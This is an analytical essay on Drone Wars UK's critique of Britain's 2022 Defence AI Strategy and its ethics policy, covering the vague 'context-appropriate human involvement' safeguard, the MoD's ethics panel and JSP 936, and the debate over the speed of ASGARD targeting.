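# Chris Cole and Drone Wars UK on Britain's 2022 Defence AI Strategy

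## The 2022 policy and its critics at Drone Wars UK

On 15 June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a plan to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into every part of the armed forces. A shorter policy paper published with it, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets the ethical terms. The MoD says it can adopt AI both quickly and responsibly. Drone Wars UK, a small British campaign group, argues that the safeguards are too weak to bind the department that wrote them. Its director, Chris Cole, and his colleagues have made this argument ever since, during a parliamentary inquiry and into 2026, by which time the British Army was developing AI that finds and ranks targets.

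### Cole and Drone Wars UK

Cole founded the group and works for it full time. Its staff page, *The Drone Wars Team*, lists two colleagues, one of them Peter Burt, who covers AI and autonomy. The group's *Index* of posts goes back to 2010, with long lists on British drone strikes, drone crashes and official secrecy. Much of the group's work consists of filing freedom-of-information requests, keeping a dataset on Britain's use of armed drones and sending evidence to parliamentary committees. Drone Wars UK was a founder member of the international Stop Killer Robots coalition and of its British counterpart. In *Killer Robots Are Coming Unless We Act Now!*, it calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

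Drone Wars UK is not neutral about the policy. It says in *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims* that its long-term aim is to end the use of armed drones and other lethal technology. A better-drafted AI policy would not satisfy the group, and some of its objections to the 2022 documents are objections to the weapons themselves. Other objections, such as the complaint that a key phrase is undefined, would also concern readers who don't object to military AI.

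### The strategy and its argument about adversaries

The strategy is mostly about management. The MoD wants to become the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation "for our size" in AI. It has four objectives: to make the department "AI ready" by training staff and modernising its data and computing, to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British firms and universities that supply it, and to shape how AI develops worldwide. The showcase example is a modest one from an exercise in May 2021, when soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade cut their planning time by using a machine-learning program to process data on terrain and surroundings, not to choose targets or fire weapons.

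The MoD justifies moving quickly by pointing to other states. Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, writes in the foreword that AI in the hands of adversaries threatens British security and that Britain must not cede them "a vital advantage". The MoD goes further in the main text, where it writes that adversaries' appetite for risk suggests they are "likely" to use AI in ways Britain would find unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds. A little later, it replaces "likely" with "we know". The examples include the S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton Russian stealth drone that Russia says has some level of AI, and a 2017 attack in which Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat full of explosives.

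Burt challenged this argument in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in April 2023. He says it amounts to saying that if we don't do this, others will, and that the same reasoning could be applied to any new weapon. He adds that little information is available about Russian or Chinese doctrine on military AI, and that the MoD does not appear to have seriously considered alternatives such as easing international tensions or agreeing controls with other countries.

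Burt is right that the examples fall short of "we know". The boat was probably a converted fishing skiff and is not evidence about AI. The Okhotnik shows that Russia is building such aircraft, but not how it would use them. But a lack of information can't support his further claim either, that there is no reason to expect Western AI weapons to do less harm. His charge about alternatives is also slightly overstated. The strategy promises to counter the spread of harmful technology, explore confidence-building measures with other states and keep nuclear weapons under human political control. However, none of these would slow Britain's own adoption of AI, which is presumably what Burt had in mind.

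### The policy and its five principles

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* starts with ambition and compares AI to electricity. Engineers planning a major electrical system first decide what they want it to do. They don't begin by debating whether electric power makes it unsafe, because they deal with safety through design, manufacture and use. The MoD wants to treat AI the same way. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

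The section on safety relies largely on existing arrangements, chiefly the Defence Safety Authority, which sets and enforces the department's internal safety rules. Where the MoD is exempt from civilian safety law, its policy is to achieve results at least as good "so far as practicable". In the section on law, the MoD promises to comply with British and international law. The section on ethics introduces five principles, which the MoD drew up with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, over more than 18 months and with advice from over 100 experts. Three annexes set out the principles in full (Annex A), the membership of an advisory panel on AI ethics (Annex B) and the British position on lethal autonomous weapons (Annex C).

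In short form, the principles are these:

- Human-centricity: the MoD must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of an attack, over the system's whole life.
- Responsibility: human beings answer for what a system does, and the means by which they control it must be clear.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
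- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended bias or harm and reduce it, including when a system learns or moves to a new setting.
- Reliability: a system must demonstrably perform as intended and be secure.

The principles apply to everything from office software to the battlefield and leave existing legal duties unchanged. The word "must" appears throughout, but other words leave the threshold to someone's discretion. Understanding has to be "appropriate", reliability has to be "suitable", and openness is required only as far as national security allows. The firmest rule is under responsibility, where the MoD forbids deploying or using any system without clear lines of accountability.

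### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

Burt takes a broad idea of an autonomous weapon from the British campaign group Article 36: a weapon that applies force based on a computer's processing of sensor data. Once someone activates it, the weapon compares what its sensors detect, such as heat, a radar echo or the outline of a vehicle, with a stored pattern called the target profile, and attacks when the two match. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Burt points out that automated air defences already have many of these features, with an operator nominally in command.

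ASGARD, the Army programme behind much of the later dispute, uses software to find and rank possible targets and suggest weapons for striking them. A person then decides. As long as the person really does decide, ASGARD is not an autonomous weapon even under Burt's broad definition. Annex C concerns weapons with some autonomy, so it applies to ASGARD only indirectly, but the five principles apply in full.

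International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, governs attacks of both kinds. The MoD sums it up in four principles. Distinction means attackers may aim at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. Necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids needless suffering. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers also have a duty of precaution. *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military*, a commentary from Queen Mary University of London, explains that those planning an attack must do everything feasible to make sure the target is military. Article 36, the treaty rule from which the campaign group takes its name, obliges governments to check whether a new weapon would be lawful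 before they adopt it.

These duties call for judgement. A sensor may recognise the shape of a tank, but that is different from weighing the tank's military value against the lives of a family sheltering next to it. The two sides are closer on this than their tone suggests, since the MoD accepts in Annex C that a weapon operating without meaningful human involvement could not satisfy the law. They disagree over how much involvement is enough and who should decide.

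### The critique from 2022 to 2026

The first reaction came in June 2022, when members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots jointly issued *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, without individual signatures. It was friendlier than most later responses. They welcomed the MoD's recognition that there should be a limit to what machines do, and that ethics as well as law should help to set it. They were also glad that Britain had dropped its earlier definition of full autonomy, which required a machine to understand a commander's broader intent and which they thought close to science fiction. They complained that the MoD had not shown where the limit lay and had not consulted the public. The MoD had consulted its hundred experts about the ethical principles, but by its own account its ethics panel played no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

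Drone Wars UK published its detailed critique, *Fine words, Few assurances*, on 5 December 2022 without a personal byline. One part covers the strategy and another the ethics policy. In the launch text, the group argues that machines lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians on a changing battlefield or to assess proportionality. It also predicts that autonomous technology will probably be used first in low-risk work such as logistics, under close supervision, and only in the longer term in weapons, with less supervision. Development was faster than this suggested. Within two and a half years the Army was testing AI in the targeting process itself, though a person still approved the strikes.

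Burt's evidence of April 2023 is in his own name, and several of its sentences match the December launch text almost word for word. It is blunter in places. The group had written that the real issue was perhaps less autonomy itself than how people control and use it, whereas Burt told the Lords that no autonomous weapon could ever be "safe, reliable, and accountable". The committee's December 2023 report did not go that far, but found that the MoD had fallen short of its claim to be ambitious, safe and responsible. Ministers replied in February 2024 with the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, which still presents the two 2022 documents as the MoD's overall approach. *Proceed in Harmony*, a post on the group's site, dismissed the reply as a restatement of existing plans. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military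 AI* names Burt as the post's author.

Drone Wars UK had meanwhile obtained some evidence through freedom-of-information requests. The strategy mentions more than 200 AI research programmes, so the group asked for the list. In July 2023 it reported that it had received 73 names and an admission that no list of 200 had ever existed. The MoD had estimated the figure from a 2019 count of about 140. Officials withheld some names on security grounds, so 73 is not the true total either. In August the group published minutes of the ethics panel's meetings. *Military AI* (2023), which has no byline, reports that guidance for putting the five principles into practice was still in draft.

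Cole's signed posts on these subjects date from 2025. In *Their drones bad! Our drones good!* he argues for spending on diplomacy and conflict prevention ahead of new drones, and in *Lucky Dip* he reviews the coming defence budget. His July 2025 post on ASGARD, a system the Army had tested in Estonia that May, bears most directly on the 2022 policy. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, who had been a member of the MoD's ethics panel in 2022, told a briefing that a targeting process which once took hours or days now took seconds or minutes. Cole replies that such speed erodes human oversight until people are "merely rubber-stamping the output of the machine". Whether that happens depends on how long an officer spends on each suggested target, and neither Walker nor Cole gives that figure.

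In January 2026 the MoD named 26 companies that will develop software for ASGARD over four years. Cole told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties" (*UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*). Joe Glenton's *UK awards AI military targeting contracts despite horrors of Gaza and Iran* (2026) quotes a clearer statement of his reasoning, that more strikes mean more danger to civilians. Drone Wars UK's posts on its site from later that year have no byline. One of them, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, counts over £5 billion for military AI in the government's four-year defence plan.

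Another, *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, puts figures on the danger. It concerns an American missile strike that killed at least 157 people at an Iranian school on 28 February 2026, during a campaign that used AI to help produce targets. If AI lets a military strike 1,000 targets in a day, the group reasons, a failure rate of just 1% could mean ten incidents of civilian harm daily. The arithmetic is correct, and the argument works even if AI is no worse than human planners. But it assumes that the extra strikes add to the total, rather than fitting the same war into fewer days, and that AI doesn't lower the failure rate. "Inevitably" is too strong for an argument that depends on those two assumptions.

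Drone Wars UK's overall verdict has hardly changed since December 2022, when it called the MoD's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". The adjectives play on the policy's title. The group thinks the MoD is ambitious about capability but timid about restraint. It objects that the MoD puts capability ahead of ethics and treats its principles as a formality it has completed, and that the condition of "context-appropriate human involvement" is too vague for outsiders to test. It also objects that the MoD declines both to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and to support a treaty to control them.

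## The charge that capability comes before ethics

Drone Wars UK bases this objection on the MoD's own wording. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* says the MoD's approach will "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. The MoD wants to achieve safe outcomes through processes across the department, not through "early self-imposed limitations", which it says technology would soon overtake. Burt takes this as a clear sign that the MoD puts capability before safeguards. He also complains that the MoD hedges its ethical commitments so that they never get in the way of development, and he questions its motive for publishing its principles. In his view, the MoD has "ticked a box" and can use the principles as a "fig-leaf" to win support from companies and universities without committing itself to real controls.

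Burt's quotation omits the word "early". The MoD objects to *early* limitations, meaning those that would rule out an idea while it is still being planned. The full passage leaves room for later limits, and the MoD accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly. A sentence Burt doesn't quote would support his charge better. In it, the MoD encourages project teams to report whatever impedes their progress, "such as policy or process", and expects someone to fix it rapidly. The MoD makes no similar offer to staff who think a project should slow down.

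### The MoD's case

The MoD denies that it has to choose between capability and ethics, and claims that responsible work "doesn't impede innovation". It argues that teams who know the rules can explore ambitious ideas with confidence, that a system has to be safe and reliable to deliver what the forces need, and that losing the trust of the public, allies or industry would slow progress. It adds that refusing to use AI might be unethical where AI would lead to a better outcome.

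This is plainly right for reliability, since the Army doesn't want software that mistakes a bus for a tank. It is less convincing for checks that take time. At a July 2022 meeting of the MoD's ethics advisers, according to notes that Drone Wars UK obtained, one member argued that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles are pointless if they never obstruct unethical conduct. The MoD has since conceded part of this. In *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the internal directive that turns the five principles into instructions, it accepts that ethical risks may require "trade-offs with operational effectiveness". So safety work sometimes reduces capability, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

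The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness. It suits an office or a supply depot, where planners can safely leave the wiring until later. But engineers can calculate what a circuit will do, whereas the MoD lists unpredictability among the main problems with AI, especially in new settings or when a system keeps learning. The MoD also admits in JSP 936 that engineers often can't trace a requirement through to the machine-learning software meant to meet it. If designers can't be sure how a weapon will behave, it is reasonable to ask at the start whether they should build it.

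The MoD also relies on the legal reviews of weapons required by Article 36, which it says assure the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. The treaty duty begins with the "study" of a new weapon, before anyone has developed or bought it, so Britain already has to do some of the early filtering that the policy plays down. But the reviews settle only whether a weapon is lawful, so a weapon can pass and still be a bad idea. The department that wants the weapon also carries out the review.

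### Adversaries, safety standards and driverless cars

Burt is right that the logic of "if we don't do this, then others will" could justify any weapon. Britain itself doesn't accept the argument in that general form. It gave up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty although Russia kept both. The MoD therefore needs to explain why AI is different. It can do so for defending ships, where a hypersonic missile may arrive before a sailor can react, but that reason doesn't apply to every part of the armed forces. Even where the MoD has a good reason to have a capability, that reason doesn't justify weaker safeguards.

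The government repeated its claim in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which described Britain's competitors as "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". In a Commons exchange that June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*, the minister was more careful and spoke of adversaries "perhaps using AI in malign ways". Some evidence for the claim has appeared since 2023. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson, 2026) describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first such case documented in Ukraine. One incident doesn't reveal a doctrine, but the MoD can now cite more than a fishing skiff and a prototype. The same article gives some support to Burt's other claim, that Western AI weapons may do no less harm. It sets out the accusations against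 Israel over its Lavender targeting system, which Israel denies, and against the United States over the Iranian school.

Burt's second argument is that the MoD's safety standard is too lax for new AI, above all in warfighting. The MoD manages AI risk on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Those responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Burt wants a precautionary standard that the MoD could relax once there was confidence in a system.

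ALARP is stricter than it sounds, because "grossly" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop spending. But nobody can weigh a risk without a fair estimate of it, and new AI with no combat record doesn't provide one. Burt has a point here, and the MoD partly addressed it in JSP 936. JSP 936 says "AI must not be adopted" where uncertainty about a system leaves too much risk, but it sets no threshold for how much is too much. It also lets teams argue that an AI system is acceptable because it is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. That argument works well enough for the MoD's own example of planning vehicle routes, but badly for targeting, where more strikes at the same error rate can mean more harm.

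The third argument has held up worst. Burt wrote in April 2023 that AI was still too fragile and error-prone for "safety-critical applications such as driverless cars", let alone for the use of force. This was an overstatement even then, because the American company Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was selling rides in several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles.

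The "let alone" still holds, however. A driverless taxi works on streets its maker has mapped, and no enemy is trying to jam or deceive its sensors. The MoD makes much the same point in JSP 936, where it tells teams that buy civilian machines to test how far performance drops outside the "possibly benign" conditions their makers designed them for. More capable AI also can't prevent every failure. In the Iranian school case, Georgia Cole and Wilkinson report allegations that the data was out of date and that the people checking the target missed the error.

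### The ethics panel's first two years

The papers that Drone Wars UK obtained through freedom of information are better evidence for the charge than what the MoD wrote, because they show what it did. They concern the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of officials, officers, academics, industry figures and campaigners that the MoD set up in 2021. Under its terms of reference, the panel was to advise on the ethical principles, a framework for putting them into practice, and the arrangements for making decisions and checking the results. By August 2023 only the principles had appeared, although officials had opened one meeting after another by urging everyone to concentrate on implementation.

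The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record a plan, at the first meeting, to meet often initially and then every quarter. The panel met twice in March 2021, then in October 2021, July 2022 and April 2023. Drone Wars UK concludes that commitment was waning, emphasising the last gap, of almost ten months, and the chair's transfer from the MoD's top civil servant to a director general. But the previous gap was nine months, so the panel had missed its timetable almost from the start. That looks more like steady neglect than decline.

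The group also quotes a panel member's remark that there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". According to the Ministry of Defence (MoD) minutes for April 2023, the speaker was Richard Moyes, the director of the campaign group Article 36, who then suggested that concrete case studies would help. His presence is evidence against the idea that the MoD picked a panel unlikely to challenge it, though the MoD's secrecy is evidence for it. The MoD refused to publish the minutes at the time, and the version it later released still has long passages blacked out, including most of the discussion of the draft framework.

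The panel could only advise, and it had no part in the policies on lethal autonomous weapons and AI safety, the two subjects on which outside ethical advice would have mattered most. Autonomous weapons had at least come up. The Ministry of Defence's minutes for October 2021 end with an instruction to officials to review whether the forthcoming paper should cover them, and the paper did so in Annex C.

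Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics who sits on the panel, told the House of Lords in 2023 that she supported it and that it was a step in the right direction, "but it is the first one". So far, members had commented on drafts sent to them. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023) quotes her as saying that meetings of an hour and a half "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She worried that practitioners left to themselves would turn broad principles into simple operational measures and miss conflicts between the principles. She wanted a separate board with "a stick", meaning the power to review or veto operations.

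Others close to the policy had seen the gap from the start. On the day the policy came out, the CDEI, which had helped the MoD write the principles, warned in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) that principles and governance were "not enough to ensure ethical outcomes" unless the whole organisation carried them out. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had commented on drafts of the strategy, recommended a panel on extreme risks from military AI. Burt, too, thought the MoD had acknowledged such risks without properly explaining how it would control them.

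### JSP 936 and what it changed

Matters improved after the summer of 2023. In September, a few weeks after Drone Wars UK released its papers, the Ministry of Defence agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings, according to its own minutes for that month. Drone Wars UK can't take all the credit, because the Lords were pressing for the same thing. Until February 2025 the panel met every four or five months, and a senior official, the second permanent secretary, chaired it again.

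JSP 936 supplied the missing framework. The MoD had issued it internally by May 2024, almost two years after the strategy, and published it that November. It applies from the earliest research to disposal. Each part of the department must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI ethics and send an annual statement of assurance, backed by evidence, to the second permanent secretary. Every project needs an ethical risk assessment at the outset. If an AI system is causing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks, the framework constrains the department by requiring the people in charge to halt the system's use or development until they can manage the danger.

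Some passages are weaker. Teams may depart from requirements that their kind of AI can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. Each use of AI gets a risk rating that determines how senior the approver must be, up to ministers in some cases. But the rating measures the risk that would remain with all the safeguards in place "and working as intended", so a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards can end up with a more junior person checking them.

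The panel, like Burt, saw the danger of a paper exercise. The Ministry of Defence's minutes for May 2024 record a warning that risk assessments "should not become a mere tick-box exercise". At the same meeting, officials asked how to balance speed and rigour when the forces need equipment urgently, and panel members doubted that the MoD should sacrifice reliability for speed.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported on progress a year after the new rules were published. The ministry had appointed the responsible officers in 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, and more than half of these organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described the work as at "a formative stage". In their statements, all the officers identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem, and turning policy into guidance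 for particular uses was still "an ongoing task". The report names no project that the rules had stopped, delayed or altered.

The MoD has done too much work on ethics for it to be only for show. It has written detailed rules, made named people responsible for them and publicly admitted that it lacks the staff to apply them properly. Burt's claim about priorities has held up better than his claim about motive. The MoD announced in June 2022 that it would adopt AI "at pace and scale", but it did not tell its staff how to do so responsibly until 2024, and in late 2025 it was still looking for people who could check the results. The rules did at least come before the Army's test of ASGARD in May 2025.

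### The unfinished revision

After February 2025 the panel didn't meet again until 3 December, a gap as long as the one Drone Wars UK had criticised. The chief scientific adviser chaired the December meeting in place of the director general for transformation, and the MoD had yet to confirm who would chair the panel in future. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials wanted to refresh the 2022 approach in light of ChatGPT and the Strategic Defence Review. Members asked to meet more often, and wanted more attention to AI agents and to ways of helping people disagree with a machine. They also wanted more about "the ethical risks of not using AI", which is much closer to the MoD's outlook than to Burt's.

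No revised policy appears to have come out by the start of December 2026. That April, defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) still relied on "our published Ethical Principles" in *Armed Forces*, a written answer to Parliament. In January 2024 officials said they were considering Taddeo's proposal for a stronger board, but the panel has not gained a veto, and the Ministry of Defence's website still describes it as having no decision-making authority.

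Burt wanted oversight from outside the MoD. He proposed a British AI Act that would ban the most harmful uses, with no exemption for the military, and a regulator at arm's length from government with "real teeth". He modelled the Act on the European Union's, which in its final form excludes military systems. The regulator is the more useful idea, because the main weakness of JSP 936 is that the MoD writes the rules, rates its own risks, grants its own exceptions and reads its own assurance statements. Secrecy would make outside inspection awkward but not impossible, since Britain already has an independent commissioner who inspects its intelligence agencies' surveillance. Burt expected the government to reject both proposals. In October 2026 Georgia Cole and Wilkinson, who see room for Britain to develop military AI responsibly, were still calling for mandatory testing and for openness about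 how the MoD puts its policy into practice.

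## What "context-appropriate human involvement" requires

The MoD's main safeguard on AI weapons is the requirement in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". To meet it, someone can either supervise the weapon while it operates or set its "operational parameters" beforehand and let it run. The MoD doesn't list the parameters, but they would presumably include where the weapon may go, for how long, and what it may attack.

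### The case for setting limits in advance

The MoD thinks constant supervision would sometimes limit a weapon unnecessarily. Its example is a ship that must fire at hypersonic missiles before a sailor could react. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* also argues, more generally, that when radar warning and impact are seconds apart, a person can't decide on each shot but can still set the rules, watch, and step in if something goes wrong. The MoD goes further, because it does not always require anyone to be watching.

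Two other passages make the condition slightly stricter. Annex C requires human involvement to be "meaningful" and to last throughout a system's life. The principle of responsibility requires the person taking charge of a system to first be satisfied that they can control it to a degree "commensurate with the various risks". This is the closest the MoD comes to setting a threshold, and the person in charge judges whether it has been met.

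### What the critics found missing

In a June 2022 statement, the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign objected that "context-appropriate human involvement" "could mean almost anything" and that the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us". Drone Wars UK repeated the complaint in an early 2026 post on the ASGARD contracts, calling the condition "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

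The 2022 statement is the more useful of the two, because the campaigners listed what they had expected to find:

- Limits on how long a weapon may operate and over how wide an area.
- A requirement that people understand the target profile, including what might trigger the weapon by mistake.
- A position on whether a machine may identify human beings and fire on them automatically.

Time and area matter because anyone who launches an attack has to judge who might be in the way. An officer can do that for one street this afternoon, but the judgement becomes less reliable over a longer time or a larger area. The International Committee of the Red Cross had already urged governments to reject autonomous weapons that apply force directly to people. The MoD says in its first principle that even the targets of an attack must be treated with respect, but it does not say whether a machine may choose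 them.

The campaigners' own standard, meaningful human control, can also be criticised as vague. Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote Richard Moyes of Article 36 as saying that it was meant to open "a space for discussion and negotiation", and they accept that nobody has settled what makes control meaningful. But campaigners and researchers have at least set out its elements: the weapon's design (which targets it can attack, and whether it fails safely), the conditions of use (where, when and for how long) and the operator's ability to understand the weapon and switch it off. An outsider could check a weapon against that list even without agreement on how much control is enough, but the MoD has published no equivalent list for "context-appropriate human involvement".

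### An illustration: the ship and the hunting drone

Two invented examples show the difference this makes. In the first, a warship's crew switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes while missiles are approaching. The gun fires only at objects flying towards the ship above a certain speed, and the officer in charge has checked the radar for airliners. In the second, the Army sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles over 400 square kilometres for six hours. Its operator has chosen the area, the time and the target profile, which combines heat with the outline of a vehicle, but nobody supervises the drone after launch.

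Both weapons could pass the British test as written, because in each case someone has set the operational parameters. The MoD would still review the drone for legality, and might decide that this context called for tighter limits. But it has published nothing to show how tight they would have to be, and the wording would allow an area of either 4 or 4,000 square kilometres.

Meaningful human control would distinguish between the ship's gun and the drone. The officer on the ship knows roughly what the gun will hit and when, but the drone's operator doesn't know which vehicles it will attack, whether a tractor with a warm engine matches the target profile, or whether refugees have started using the road since take-off. To meet the campaigners' standard, the operator would have to limit the area and flight time enough to know these things, or keep watching and be able to call the drone off.

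Existing weapons are close to this. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone searches for 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones and they had locked on to the wrong site by themselves. In that case, a limit on area would have helped only if the drones could still determine their location.

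The MoD also chose the example that its critics find easiest to accept, a warship defending itself. In 2020 the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx gun, which protects warships, and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. They operate within tight limits in fairly controlled settings, they target munitions rather than people, and a person can override them. The ship is therefore a good argument for an exception for last-ditch defence, but not for accepting any weapon whose limits are set in advance. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a questioner on the Lords committee drew a similar distinction, suggesting that "you could have almost full autonomy" for a ship defending itself in an obvious battle, but that wider uses raised the question of how much effective human control to keep.

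### Evidence from air defence

Bode and Watts doubt that even air defence is as well controlled as the campaigners assumed. Their study, which the University of Southern Denmark published with Drone Wars UK, starts with a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems used by at least 60 states. They compiled it from manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' publications, think-tank reports and the press. Where they could, they recorded how quickly each system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can track at once, as rough signs of how much a person is left to control.

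They then examined five failures. An American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Missiles destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft, one of them an RAF Tornado.

Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), the group's summary of the study, attributes the loss of control to the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands they place on operators. As machines took over more of the work, operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them. They have less to do, but what remains is harder, because they must spot the machine's mistakes with little time and incomplete information. Several short-range systems react in about six seconds. Bode and Watts ask whether anyone could think about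 a target and call off the attack in that time.

Bode and Watts also borrow a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before attacking. At the second, the person chooses from a list of targets the computer suggests. At the third, the person only approves a target the computer has chosen, at the fourth has limited time to veto it, and at the fifth has no part in the attack. Bode and Watts argue that at high speed approval becomes a veto, even if the rules still call it approval. In their view, control stays meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice instead of trusting it.

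The study is better evidence of how control can fail than of how often it does. All five cases ended in disaster, and Bode and Watts did not compare them with engagements in which operators had coped. They acknowledge that public sources are vague and that armed forces may not use every automatic mode they have. Automation was also not clearly at fault in every case. The US Navy's inquiry into Flight 655 found that the ship's computers had shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. Bode and Watts are academics, but the study is not fully independent of the critics, because Drone Wars UK helped to publish it and Cole and Burt commented on drafts.

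How far the lesson carries over depends on the weapon. Air-defence crews have less time than almost anyone, so an officer planning a strike on a parked tank ought to do better. But an incoming missile is much easier to recognise than the right vehicle in a busy town. Bode and Watts have since studied loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack and so resemble the hunting drone more closely. The Center for War Studies' *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* reports that this work also points to an immediate need for regulation.

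### The government's replies

The demand for an explanation reached Parliament within three months. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a question of 5 September 2022 about how the MoD planned to elaborate on the phrase, so that officials and officers would have guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie answered for the department. The exchange did not settle the matter. Forces News reported that James Cartlidge, a later defence minister, repeated the phrase in the Commons when a former cabinet minister raised concerns about AI weapons. In their February 2024 response to the Lords committee, ministers stood by the 2022 documents.

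The MoD has a reason for not setting a single rule. It says that the right degree of autonomy and type of control need careful thought "on a case-by-case basis", and a rule written for an anti-missile gun would suit a hunting drone badly. But the critics had not asked for a single rule. The MoD could publish the factors it weighs, or a few worked cases, and still decide each case separately. JSP 936 sets out who must assess and approve a project, which is a separate question from what factors they should weigh.

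Some of the evidence to the Lords committee was more favourable. Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, described military AI as replacing human control of one specific function at a time, and wrote that problems of terminology had often frustrated the talks in Geneva. A phrase about human involvement could help there, since diplomats can discuss it without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. A witness in a UK Parliament hearing transcript called the government "constructive" for offering a term that others could work with, and thought its insistence that responsibility can't pass to a machine was "an excellent starting point". The same witness said that the work of defining the concept "has yet to be done". Supporters and critics therefore agree that the phrase is undefined, but disagree about whether it is a starting point or a way to avoid the issue. That question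 was easier to leave open in 2023 than it is now.

Ministers' descriptions of human control over British weapons have become less strict since 2014. In November of that year the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever, whom Bode and Watts quote, told Parliament that a person assessed every target in British operations and authorised every release of weapons. The few defensive systems that found their own targets, such as Phalanx, still needed a person's authority to fire. In May 2026 Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

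Carns insisted that his views were consistent with current policy. He was right about the wording, because limits set in advance are enough to satisfy it. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions would put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility and civilian protection. International law experts also told it that no specific British commitment explicitly forbids doing so. The condition does exclude a weapon with neither supervision nor limits, but probably no army would want one, so "almost anything" is only a small exaggeration.

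### ASGARD and the argument about speed

ASGARD poses a different problem, because a person approves each strike. In his July 2025 post for Drone Wars UK, Cole quotes an account of how the system worked in Estonia. Software from the German company Helsing identified targets, and a network from the American company Anduril carried the data. The targets then went to another system, PRIISM, for legal review, an estimate of likely civilian harm and the choice of a weapon. On Sharkey's scale, ASGARD is somewhere between a person choosing from the computer's list and a person approving the computer's choice.

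Cole's claim that people end up "rubber-stamping" the results depends on the pressure that speed puts on the person approving them. Computers can speed up finding and ranking targets but not the officer's thinking, so the officer becomes the slowest part of the process and everyone else has a reason to hurry them. Without time to recheck the evidence, the officer can only trust the machine or delay the attack.

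The strike on the Iranian school in February 2026 offers some support. Drone Wars UK, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that American staff reassessed more than a thousand possible targets in days, when similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, the American targeting system, and that some had expected it to flag out-of-date information. Cole had warned of something very close to this seven months earlier. However, the officials were anonymous, and the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a feature that looks for reasons to reject a target, so software can also help with the checking.

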